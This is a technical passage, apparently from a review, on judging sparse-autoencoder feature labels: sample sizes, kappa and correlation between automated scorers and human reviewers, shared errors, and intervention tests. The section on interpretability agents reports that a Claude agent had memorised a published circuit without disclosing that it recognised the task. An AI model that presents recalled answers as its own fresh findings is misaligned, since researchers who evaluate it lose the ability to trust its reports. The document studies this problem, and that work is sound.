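| Features reviewed | Judged interpretable | 95% interval | Interpretable features in the SAE |
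|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 61–92% | 10,100–15,100 |
| 50 | 40 | 66–90% | 10,900–14,700 |
| 200 | 160 | 74–85% | 12,100–14,000 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77–82% | 12,700–13,500 |

When reviewers estimate the share of an SAE's features with a given property, the precision of the estimate depends on how many features they review and hardly at all on the size of the SAE. Reviewing 30 features gives as precise an estimate for an SAE with 49,000 features as for one with 16,000. Reviewing 50 instead of 30 makes the estimate only a little more precise.

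Small samples are even less reliable for comparisons. Kissane and colleagues judged 80% of the features interpretable in one layer of GPT-2 small and 60% in another. With 30 features from each layer, chance could easily explain that gap, though not the one between 97% and 60%.

Rare problems are the hardest to rule out. If none of 30 reviewed features has a certain fault, as many as 9.5% of all features could still have it, or about 1,550 out of 16,384. If only 20 features in the SAE concern a topic of interest, a random sample of 30 has less than a 4% chance of including any of them. In that case, it makes more sense to search for the relevant features and review them all.

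These intervals account only for sampling error. They are calculated as if every verdict were correct, so they leave out errors from anchoring, leniency or missing expertise. Reviewing more features doesn't reduce those errors.

### Why people are still the standard

Despite these faults, human review is necessary because labels are meant to inform people, and only people can show what a label conveys to them. If people who read "units of measurement" can't work out which passages the feature responds to, the label has failed, even if an automated scorer does well with it. The scorer might rely on associations that no human reader shares.

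Human reviewers can't establish that a label is true just by agreeing on it. In the BERT study, someone could write a clear label that fit every sentence they were shown, and a second reader of the same sentences might well have agreed, yet the neuron responded to something else in another collection of sentences. Reviewers may also reject a feature as meaningless when the model depends on it, because the feature represents a distinction for which people have no ready word.

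A good review therefore has people apply the label to new text, preferably from a different source, and checks their answers against the recorded activations, as Bouchacourt and Brison did with their experts.

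## Measuring and interpreting agreement between scorer and reviewers

Once reviewers have rated a sample of features, researchers can compare their ratings with the automated scores for the same features. They usually want to know whether the scorer can replace human reviewers on the many features that nobody will review. The answer depends on how they measure agreement and whether the scorer and the reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes.

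### Three measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of features on which the scorer and the reviewer give the same verdict, such as "pass" or "fail". It shows how often one could replace the other without changing the result. But two raters can agree often by chance. If each passed 95% of labels at random, they would agree about 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

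$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce. If the scorer passes a share $s$ of the labels and the reviewer passes a share $r$, then

$$p_e = sr + (1-s)(1-r)$$

Kappa is 1 when the scorer and reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. It shows whether they pass the same features, not just a similar number of them.

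Kappa is hard to compare between samples because it depends on how common each verdict is. Two raters who agree on 90% of labels have a kappa of 0.8 if each passes half of them, but −0.05 if each passes 95%. So a low kappa may only mean that the sample contained very few bad labels.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, needs no pass mark. It measures how closely the scorer and the reviewers agree on the order of the features, which is what matters when researchers want to pick the best ones. It doesn't measure differences in strictness. Suppose five features have automated scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and reviewers rate them 80, 60, 50, 40 and 30 out of 100. The rank correlation is 1. But with pass marks of 0.7 for the scorer and 70 for the reviewers, the scorer passes all five features and the reviewers pass one, so raw agreement is 20% and kappa is 0.

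### Kappa for 723 features

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched for SAE features that change the personality a language model shows in its writing, such as how extraverted it sounds. They found 723 candidates and generated text with each one raised and lowered. Another language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, judged whether the text was coherent and showed a clear shift in the trait. Three psychologists judged the same candidates independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. These judgments concern a feature's effect rather than a text label, but agreement is calculated the same way for both.

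| | Psychologists: valid | Psychologists: not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: valid | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model: not valid | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The model and the psychologists agree on 103 + 402 = 505 features, or 70%. Chance would produce

$$p_e = \frac{286}{723}\times\frac{138}{723} + \frac{437}{723}\times\frac{585}{723} = 0.076 + 0.489 = 0.565$$

so kappa is (0.698 − 0.565)/(1 − 0.565), or about 0.31. The 70% looks much worse beside a rule that rejects every feature. That rule would agree with the psychologists 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

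Neither figure shows how often the model rejected valid features and how often it kept invalid ones. The model kept 75% of the features that the psychologists considered valid, but only 36% of the features it kept were valid. Whether that is good enough depends on whether people review the model's picks. A team that reviewed only those 286 features would have 60% less work but lose a quarter of the valid features, which may be a reasonable trade. A team that accepted the picks without review would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that the model is a useful assistant but that precision requires human oversight.

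Agreement was low partly because the model was too lenient, even though its instructions were to reject a feature when unsure. It accepted 286 features, about twice the 138 that the psychologists accepted. Even if its picks had included all 138, kappa would have been only 0.53. With a model that gave graded scores, raising the pass mark could fix some of this.

Before their discussion, the three psychologists had an average Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.74, ranging from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. People could apply the criteria fairly consistently, so the question doesn't seem to have been too vague, but the model applied the criteria differently.

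### Published comparisons for feature labels

Paulo and colleagues compared five automated scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Reviewers read a label beside a passage and rated it from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens). Each label's rating is an average over at least five passages, and the study used 700 passages in total.

| Automated score | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
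|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 labels, the 95% interval around 0.69 runs from about 0.55 to 0.79, so fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance. Its lead over surprisal and embedding is probably real.

Fuzzing's first place is surprising because its scores were so unstable in the repeat runs by Van der Ben and colleagues. A score's correlation with anything else can't normally exceed the square root of its reliability, so fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 with human judgments would require a reliability of at least 0.48. Van der Ben and colleagues never measured an ICC above 0.35 for fuzzing. The two studies most likely used different versions of the task, since the scorer in the repeat runs barely beat guessing. The evidence that fuzzing correlates with human judgments therefore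 applies only to the version that Paulo and colleagues used.

The human ratings may also share a weakness with fuzzing on random non-activating passages, which is lenient towards broad labels. The wording of the top option suggests that reviewers saw passages on which the feature was active. If they saw no others, their ratings measured recall and couldn't detect a label that was too broad. In the made-up measurement example, "units of measurement" would do well with both methods, and their shared failure to detect that it is too broad would count as agreement.

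People and the scorer were also doing different tasks, which tends to lower a correlation. When Paulo and Belrose gave people and Claude the same intruder task, the scores had a correlation of 0.83.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about a training method that makes SAE features less likely to split or absorb one another, but it also reports two measures of agreement between an automated scorer and human reviewers, which gave very different results on the same data. To score each label, GPT-5-mini predicted which of 15 passages would activate the feature, and the score was the share of correct predictions. Three people did the same for 30 features, making 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their feature scores and GPT-5-mini's was only 0.74.

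Chance doesn't explain the 97.3% agreement between the model and the reviewers. In one of the paper's example prompts, for a feature about round shapes, six of the 15 passages (40%) contain a word such as "round" or "circular". If the reviewers and the model each marked about 40% of passages as matching, chance agreement would be 52% and kappa would be about 0.94.

The correlation is lower because nearly all the features scored well. The average for these SAEs was about 0.92, or roughly one wrong answer in 15 for a typical feature. One different answer moves a feature's score by nearly seven percentage points. About 12 of each person's 450 predictions differed from the model's, enough to reorder features with such close scores. GPT-5-mini can apparently replace a person in judging passages, but its ranking of 30 good features is less dependable. The correlations for the three people were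 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86, a spread that chance could explain with so few features.

Reviewers in this study wrote their own labels before making predictions, while GPT-5-mini used labels from a language model. A difference in scores could therefore come from the labels or from how people and the model applied them. Jin and colleagues repeated the automated scoring with GPT-5. Its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of SAE, so GPT-5-mini's scores were closer to GPT-5's than to the reviewers'.

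In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 100 features. Both categorized each feature as low-level, high-level or undiscernible and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and the annotators put nearly identical shares of features in each category, and their ratings differed by less than two points for most features. Neither result shows strong agreement, although Shi and colleagues interpret them that way.

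GPT-4o and the annotators could report matching shares and still disagree on every feature. If GPT-4o called features 1 to 50 low-level and the rest high-level, and the annotators did the reverse, both would report 50% of each. The rating differences are also weak evidence of agreement, because GPT-4o's average rating for these SAEs was above 4.4, which leaves little room to differ. If two raters ignored the features and each randomly gave a 5 in 50% of cases, a 4 in 40% and a 3 in 10%, they would average 4.4 and be within one point of each other 90% of the time. A cross-tabulation of the two sets of verdicts, or a kappa calculated from it, would have shown whether GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on individual features.

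### Features that people disagree about

An overall agreement figure also combines easy cases with ones that divide the reviewers. The clearest evidence of this comes from software engineering. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three sets of human ratings and grouped the items by how closely people agreed on them. One set covers 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to changes in their code. Six people and GPT-4 rated how well each message explained the reason for the change, from 0 to 4.

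The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters and counts small disagreements less than large ones. The third column compares individual reviewers with one another. The fourth compares each reviewer with the median of the other five, and the last compares GPT-4 with the median of all six.

| Human ratings | Share of messages | Between individuals | One person and the rest | GPT-4 and all six |
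|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Identical | 21% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| One point apart at most | 29% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Two or more points apart | 50% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

GPT-4 looks almost as good as a person overall, but it does much worse than a person on the messages that people found clear. The 0.58 may exaggerate the gap, because alpha, like kappa, can be low despite high agreement when nearly every item gets the same rating.

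On the contested messages, the fair comparison for GPT-4's 0.63 is the 0.57 in the fourth column, not the 0.40 for agreement between individual people. GPT-4 was compared with the median of six ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, so anyone will agree with it more closely than with a single person. This explains most of GPT-4's lead over the 0.40, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

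Choosing items because people disagreed on them also favours the model. The raters whose disagreement led to an item being chosen will necessarily have low agreement on it, but a rater who played no part in the choice won't. He et al. demonstrated this on summaries of Java code. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat the human baseline by 0.43 on the contested summaries. When they put a person in the model's place and let the other two raters determine which summaries were contested, that person led by 0.48 and GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 on the same summaries.

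The newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, showed no consistent improvement over the older ones and were below the human baseline overall in nearly every comparison.

The same analysis would suit feature labels. Several people would rate a shared set of features, and researchers would compare the scorer with a held-out reviewer, separately for clear and contested features. A scorer that fails on features everyone finds obvious needs fixing, but one that differs from the majority on a contested feature may be giving a reasonable answer. He et al. say the human baseline needs at least four raters to work well, more than most feature studies have used.

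### Models that agree with each other

Checking a scorer against a second language model costs less than checking it against people, but it can be misleading. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) shows this with a task in astronomy. Two human raters, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, and five language models judged whether later papers had answered each of the same 90 research questions, using four categories from "answered" to "not addressed".

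| Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human raters | 0.17 |
| The professional team and each model | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| The non-expert and each model | −0.03 to 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

Someone who ran only the two newest models would have reported a kappa of 0.60 with no reason to suspect a problem. With 90 questions, a kappa of 0.17 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.32, which is far below 0.60. The interval is wide enough that the professional team may have agreed with the models about as well as with the other human.

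Mao blames the categories, which careful people interpret differently. The models may agree because they learned similar habits from similar training data, or because they follow written definitions more literally than people do, and the kappa can't distinguish between these explanations. The highest figure for any pair of models was 0.71, for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. It probably reflects a shared default, since both put almost every question into two of the four categories.

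A model's agreement with itself is another useful comparison. When Mao reran GPT-4.1 with the same prompt, kappa was 0.91 to 0.95. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered kappa to 0.68, and replacing the category names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions lowered it to 0.57. If a scorer's verdicts on feature labels change this much with the prompt's wording, its agreement with reviewers will also depend on that wording.

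It therefore makes sense to measure agreement between reviewers first. In the personality study, the psychologists agreed well with one another and poorly with the model, so the model was the problem. In the astronomy study, people didn't agree with one another either, so a better model would not have helped much, though clearer categories might have.

### Why shared mistakes weaken the evidence

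Agreement is persuasive only if the scorer and the reviewers would have made different mistakes. Suppose half of 1,000 labels are right, and the scorer and the reviewers each pass 90% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones. Either one alone passes 450 right labels and 150 wrong ones, so a label that passes has a 75% chance of being right.

If the second check's mistakes are independent of the first's, 405 right labels and 45 wrong ones pass both checks, and the chance that a label passing both is right rises to 90%. If the second check always gives the same verdict as the first, 450 right labels and 150 wrong ones pass both, and the chance stays at 75%. The middle row of the table is for checks whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 among right labels and also among wrong ones.

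| Relationship between the checks | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance that a label with two passes is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 70% | 0.38 | 90% |
| Partly shared mistakes | 85% | 0.69 | 81% |
| Identical verdicts | 100% | 1 | 75% |

Kappa, which measures how much the scorer and reviewers agree beyond chance, rises when both judge labels accurately and would be 1 if neither made mistakes. It also rises when they make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that a label is correct. Kappa alone can't distinguish between these two cases.

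Adding a second check can even make the labels that pass slightly less likely to be right. If the two checks make independent mistakes on right labels but always pass the same wrong ones, 405 right labels and 150 wrong ones would pass both, and the chance that a passing label is right would fall from 75% to 73%. This could easily happen with feature labels. A reviewer may reject a right label through inattention, independently of the scorer, while a label that is slightly too broad tends to pass both checks for the same reason.

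Scorers and reviewers are most likely to share mistakes when they see the same passages. If both see only top activating examples, neither can detect how the feature behaves at weaker activations. If all the text comes from one source, both can accept a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere, as people did with BERT's neurons. Reviewers who read the label or its score before judging the feature will also tend to agree with the scorer.

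Changing the evidence reviewers see is better than switching to a different scorer, which leaves most of these problems in place. Reviewers can judge passages from a second source, or near misses that the scorer wasn't given. They can also do an intruder test, which doesn't use the label and so avoids mistakes caused by its wording. These changes may well lower kappa, but a label that passes both the scorer's check and the reviewers' is then more likely to be right.

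### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The calculation above assumed that researchers know how accurate each check is. They can't work this out from the two sets of verdicts alone, even when the checks' mistakes are independent. The two verdicts on a label can combine in four ways, and the shares of labels in each must add up to 100%, so the data provide only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the share of labels that are right, and each check's pass rates for right and wrong labels.

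Suppose 45% of labels pass both checks, 15% pass only the scorer's check, 15% pass only the reviewers' check, and 25% pass neither. All three explanations below fit these figures exactly. For simplicity, the two checks are equally accurate in each explanation.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 50% | 80% | 36% |
| Right labels that each check passes | 90% | 75% | 100% |
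| Wrong labels that each check passes | 30% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Chance that a label with two passes is right | 90% | 100% | 80% |

In explanation B, the checks are too strict but never pass a wrong label. In explanation C, they pass every right label and more than a third of the wrong ones. More verdicts of the same kind would make the four shares more precise but would not show which explanation is true.

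Medical researchers face the same problem when they have two tests for a disease and no definitive way to diagnose it. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) shows that adding a second population can solve the problem if the two populations have different disease rates. The second population provides three more numbers and adds only one unknown, its own disease rate, for a total of six numbers and six unknowns.

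For example, suppose each check passes 42% of the labels in a second set of features. Explanation A predicts that 23% of the labels will pass both checks, B predicts 32%, and C predicts 20%. With enough features, the observed share would show which explanation fits.

The method relies on two assumptions that are doubtful for feature labels. The checks must make independent mistakes, but a label that is too broad can easily make their mistakes correlated. Each check must also be equally accurate on both sets. A label about something unrelated is much easier to reject than one that is nearly right, so shuffled labels are not an ideal second set, despite the advantage that nearly all of them are wrong. Features from two layers of the same model might be a better choice, if the explainer makes similar kinds of mistakes in both. Because the method estimates six unknowns from six numbers, the data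 cannot also test the assumptions.

A third check can replace the second population. Three checks have eight possible combinations of results, which provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. But all three checks must make independent mistakes, and a second language model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the first's.

Researchers can record a feature's activation on any passage. If reviewers predict which new passages will activate a feature, a program can grade their answers and the scorer's against the same recorded activations, which measures accuracy directly on those passages. Agreement matters more for judgements that can't be checked against recorded activations, such as whether a label is clear or whether a feature has one meaning or two.

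### Agreement with published explanations

Researchers sometimes check a model's explanation against a published human analysis instead of commissioning new reviews. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) examined this approach on circuits, groups of components inside a language model that carry out a task. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on each component and described its role. GPT-5 then compared these descriptions with those in published analyses of six tasks. The agent seemed competitive with human researchers, but there were several reasons to doubt the result.

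The published explanations weren't always reliable. Earlier researchers had described one component of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this and correctly gave a different description would lose marks.

Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list the components of a well-known GPT-2 circuit and say what they do. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering the same circuit. Claude's memorisation would have been easy to miss because, during the analysis, Claude didn't mention recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terminology, and still made mistakes. For another task, Claude could guess a mechanism close to the published one without running experiments.

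To test whether the agent used its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with increasing amounts of shuffled data. This would hardly have affected an agent that relied only on memory. The agent's accuracy fell substantially once shuffled data made up more than 70% of the mix, so it can't have relied on memory alone. Smaller amounts made little difference, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because the original pattern was still visible through the noise.

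Feature labels carry the same risk. Neuronpedia publishes labels for many well-known SAEs, and some of them may be in a language model's training data. A version of the shuffling test would be easy to run. Researchers could move the activation marks to random tokens and prompt the explainer for a new label. If the explainer still produces the published label, it is probably drawing on its training data or on the general topic of the passages. A newly trained SAE has no published labels, but the explainer can still predict that some features will be about code or place names.

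### How to read agreement and disagreement

Agreement between the scorer and reviewers on a random sample supports using the scorer on the remaining features of the same SAE, with the same explainer and way of choosing passages. The support is weaker for a different SAE or a newer explainer, because a better explainer may make subtler mistakes that both the scorer and the reviewers are more likely to miss. The agreement also doesn't support using the scorer on kinds of text that neither it nor the reviewers saw.

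The sample should match how researchers will use the scores. A correlation over all features can be high just because the scorer separates terrible labels from good ones. Researchers who plan to use only labels that score above 0.9 need to know how well the scorer and reviewers agree within that group. Results from Jin and colleagues suggest that the scorer and reviewers could agree much less on how to rank those labels.

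Disagreements have several possible causes, and the direction helps to narrow them down.

| Automated score | Human rating | Possible causes | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The scoring items were too easy, the label is too vague to help a person, or the reviewers lacked specialist knowledge | Score the label again with near misses, then ask a specialist |
| Low | High | Reviewers saw only top examples, the scorer couldn't apply the label, or the metric doesn't suit it | Show reviewers the passages that the scorer got wrong |
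| Low | Low | The label is wrong, the feature has no clear meaning, or its meaning lies in its effect on the output | Run an intruder test, and write a new label if people can find the intruder |
| Either | Reviewers disagree | The instructions are unclear, or the feature is a borderline case | Ask the reviewers for their reasons before blaming the scorer |

When a label gets a low score but a high rating, either the reviewers or the scorer could be wrong. Reviewers who saw only centimetres, grams and litres would approve "units of measurement", while testing the scorer on hours and degrees would show that the label is too broad. The researcher's label that covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" also got a poor detection score, but possibly because the scorer struggled with its qualifications. The recorded activations can help separate the two cases. If the feature is inactive on passages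 that clearly fit the label, the label is too broad. If the scorer rejected passages that clearly fit and do activate the feature, the scorer is wrong.

When the scorer and reviewers make the same mistake about a label, they agree on it, so examining only their disagreements would miss the mistake. It is therefore worth taking a small random sample of labels that passed both checks and testing them on harder passages from a new source. If 10 out of 50 fail, about a fifth of all the labels that passed both checks would probably fail too.

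## Testing a label by changing the feature

A label can predict a feature's activations perfectly and still give the wrong idea of what the feature does. In the made-up measurement example, the feature is active on "centimetres" in "Cut the plank to 40 centimetres". By then the word is already in the text, so the feature can only affect what the model writes next, such as "long" or "wide". Someone who took the label "units of measurement" to mean that the feature makes the model write units could easily be wrong.

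The effects of some real features are harder to guess. Liu and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on "progress" and related words. Intervening on it made the model more likely to write British English forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that a label written from activating examples describes only what the SAE's encoder responds to, not what its decoder adds to the model's activations.

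### How an intervention works

An intervention sets a feature's activation to a chosen value while the model runs. To change the activation of feature $i$ from $f_i(x)$ to $c$, researchers replace the model's activations $x$ with

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. Setting $c$ to zero removes the feature, and a large $c$ amplifies it, which researchers call steering. They then read the model's probabilities for the next token or let it write some text, and check whether the change fits the label.

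Removing a feature tests whether the model relies on it in text where it is normally active. Amplifying it shows what effects the feature can have, including in text where it is normally inactive.

Both tests need a control, because almost any change to the activations disturbs the output a little. Suppose the model gives "long", "wide" and "thick" a combined probability of 0.60 after "The plank is 40 centimetres". If removing the measurement feature lowers this to 0.35, and removing another feature of similar size lowers it only to 0.58, the measurement feature probably helps the model name a dimension.

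Liu and Deng ran a test like this on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used only the SAE's and model's weights to pick features that should promote a group of related tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". They removed each feature where it was most active and measured the change in its top token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the test, the change was larger than for a control feature of matched size that was active at the same position. However, only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models met the criteria, so the result doesn't apply to most features.

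### Testing GPT-4's best neuron labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known failure of high-scoring labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons, first on new sentences and then with interventions.

For the first test, Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. They also searched a large collection of text for words that did activate the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those fit the label. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid, and the researchers excluded faulty or ambiguous ones.

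Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so about a third of the words that fit a label didn't activate the neuron, and half of the words that activated it didn't fit the label. For example, one neuron labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns was active on "themselves" but not on "herself". The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons.

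The original scores did not predict this. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, although all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. Huang and colleagues blame the original scores' use of top-and-random sampling, which tends to hide that a label is too broad.

The intervention test was stricter than removing a neuron, because the neuron had to carry a specific piece of information:

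1. Choose a task that the model always gets right and that depends on the concept in the label, such as completing "The year after 2023 is".
2. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run the first prompt again with the recorded activation swapped in.
4. Check whether the answer changes from 2024 to 2001.

Huang and colleagues swapped groups of neurons whose labels mentioned the same concept: numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations. These concepts cover about 80,000 labels. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they compared neurons ranked by GPT-4's scores with random neurons and with neurons whose activations best matched the concept.

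On most tasks, the neurons picked out by GPT-4's labels changed the answer about as often as random ones. Numbers were the exception, but even there, neurons chosen by activation did far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. So the test could detect neurons that mattered, but the labels mostly failed to identify them. However, the comparison somewhat favours the activation-based ranking, because that ranking used the same test inputs.

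The result is weaker evidence against any single label, because Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the answer as expected. Even a perfect label for one neuron would therefore have failed. They conclude that individual neurons are too small a unit to explain the model's behaviour. Liu and Deng's test shows that single SAE features can have measurable effects, so labels for features have a better chance of passing.

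### Intervention scoring

To score labels by their effects, Paulo and colleagues measure whether the text a model writes under an intervention makes the label easier to guess. They cut off each test passage at the first token that activates the feature and let the model write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the activation raised. The score for a label $z$ is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log p(z \mid t'_x) - \log p(z \mid t_x)\right]$$

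where $t_x$ is the normal continuation of passage $x$, $t'_x$ is the one written under the intervention, and $p$ is the probability that a scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, assigns to the label after reading the text. A score of 0.7 means that the label typically becomes about twice as probable.

A strong enough push would give almost any feature a high score. If it made the model write "grams" over and over, the label "grams" would be easy to guess, even if the feature had little effect at normal strength. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength, which they define as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without and with the intervention:

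$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_w p(w \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(w \mid x)}{p_I(w \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $p$ and $p_I$ are the probabilities of token $w$ before and after the change. If two tokens each had a probability of 50% before the change, a shift to 80% and 20% gives a divergence of 0.22, and a shift to 90% and 10% gives 0.51. A program adjusts the size of the change to each feature until the divergence is within about 10% of the target.

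The labels for this test are also based on the effects of changing the feature. An explainer reads ten passages, along with the tokens whose probabilities rose most, and summarises what the feature promotes. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, these labels scored higher than both labels for an SAE with random directions and the same labels shuffled between features. The gap between real and random features grew with stronger interventions. Scores were also higher in later layers, where features are closer to the output.

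In the same layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which measure whether a label identifies the activating tokens. Features with easily described inputs tended, if anything, to have effects that were harder to describe. The feature that promotes words about reputation, for example, had a detection score of only 0.6. The correlation doesn't show that a good description of a feature's inputs is a bad description of its effects, because the two scores for each feature came from different labels. In early layers there was little correlation, because nearly all the intervention scores were low.

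### Labels written from a feature's effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared ordinary labels with labels from two output-based methods. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into logits, which gives a list of tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. Token change amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which tokens' logits change most. In both methods, an explainer writes the label from the resulting tokens.

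The output test checked a label against the feature's effects. The model continued three short openings, such as "I think", at four intervention strengths, and did the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini read the label and the three sets of text and picked the set that matched the label, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A label passed this test if the first five had the higher average activation.

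The table gives the share of labels that passed. The residual stream is the running total of activations that a model passes from layer to layer.

| Evidence used for the label | Llama 3.1 8B feed-forward layers: input | Output | GPT-2 small residual stream: input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Vocabulary projection | 20% | 48% | 24% | 43% |
| Token change | 25% | 53% | 25% | 43% |
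| All three, in one label | 63% | 52% | 60% | 47% |
| All three, as joined labels | 39% | 56% | 42% | 47% |

Labels based on activating examples were much better at predicting inputs. On the output test, the advantage of output-based labels depended on the model. The advantage was clear in Gemma 2's residual stream, where vocabulary projection reached 57% and activating examples 49%. For the settings in the table, the differences between single methods were small. Combining the evidence worked better in both models, which suggests that the methods provide different information.

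Output-based labels also take little computing to produce. For the feed-forward neurons of Gemma 2 2B, vocabulary projection needed less than a hundredth of the computing used to collect activating examples. The labels can also help find inputs that activate seemingly dead features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for such features, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the start-of-text marker, so they don't show that the features matter in ordinary text.

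### One label for each end

When a label combines inputs and effects, it can be unclear which of the two it describes. Liu and colleagues' agent instead writes an input label, an output label and a functional label that connects them. For one feature, the input label describes tourism, the output label describes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, and the functional label describes a link from tourism to specific places.

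A language model scores the output label by checking which promoted tokens the label covers and subtracting a penalty for suppressed tokens it wrongly includes. With another prompt, a language model rates the functional label from 1 to 5, and 4 is a pass. On 100 features, the agent's output labels averaged 67%, compared with 28% for token change. However, as with its input labels, the agent had used the same score to revise them.

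Liu and colleagues took 215 features with good input and output labels and classified how the two labels were related. The table compares their results with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' manual analysis of 100 features whose labels had passed both tests.

| Relationship between inputs and effects | Liu and colleagues | Gur-Arieh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially the same concept | 29% | 41% |
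| Different but related | 64% | 46% |
| No clear connection | 7% | 13% |

Both studies used Gemma 2 SAEs but different definitions, so the exact shares aren't comparable. In both, fewer than half of the features had the same input and output meaning. Few had no visible connection between the two, so an input label is often a useful clue to a feature's effect but rarely an accurate description of it.

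Two researchers with SAE experience also checked 40 features without seeing the agent's scores. They rated how plausible each functional label was. One researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the automated score on 38 features, and the other's matched on 37. The agreement is strong, but with so few features the true rates could be as low as about 80%. The check covered only the functional score, so it doesn't show whether people would agree with the input and output scores.

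The researchers agreed less about how the two ends were related, choosing the same category for only 70% of the features. The shares in the table could therefore change noticeably with a different classifier.

### Interpretability and steering

If labels that predict activation also identify features with useful effects, SAEs with higher interpretability scores should be better for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 90 SAEs of five types, trained on three language models. The interpretability score was a form of detection accuracy. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combined scores for whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

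The interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that the more interpretable SAE in a random pair also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with about 50 active features per token (0.54) and disappeared for the least sparse ones. Because the study compares whole SAEs, it can't show whether a better label for one feature predicts better steering with that feature.

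Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. They report that the link with interpretability then vanished, with a correlation of −0.07. But this correlation is between interpretability and each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final steering score. SAEs that started with low scores had more room for a large percentage improvement, and they also tended to be less interpretable. The result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the features that steer best.

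For single features, measuring the effect directly seems to be a better guide. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features with high output scores steer more effectively. One feature with a high input score was active on "primary", but steering strongly with it only made the model repeat "school", as if completing "primary school".

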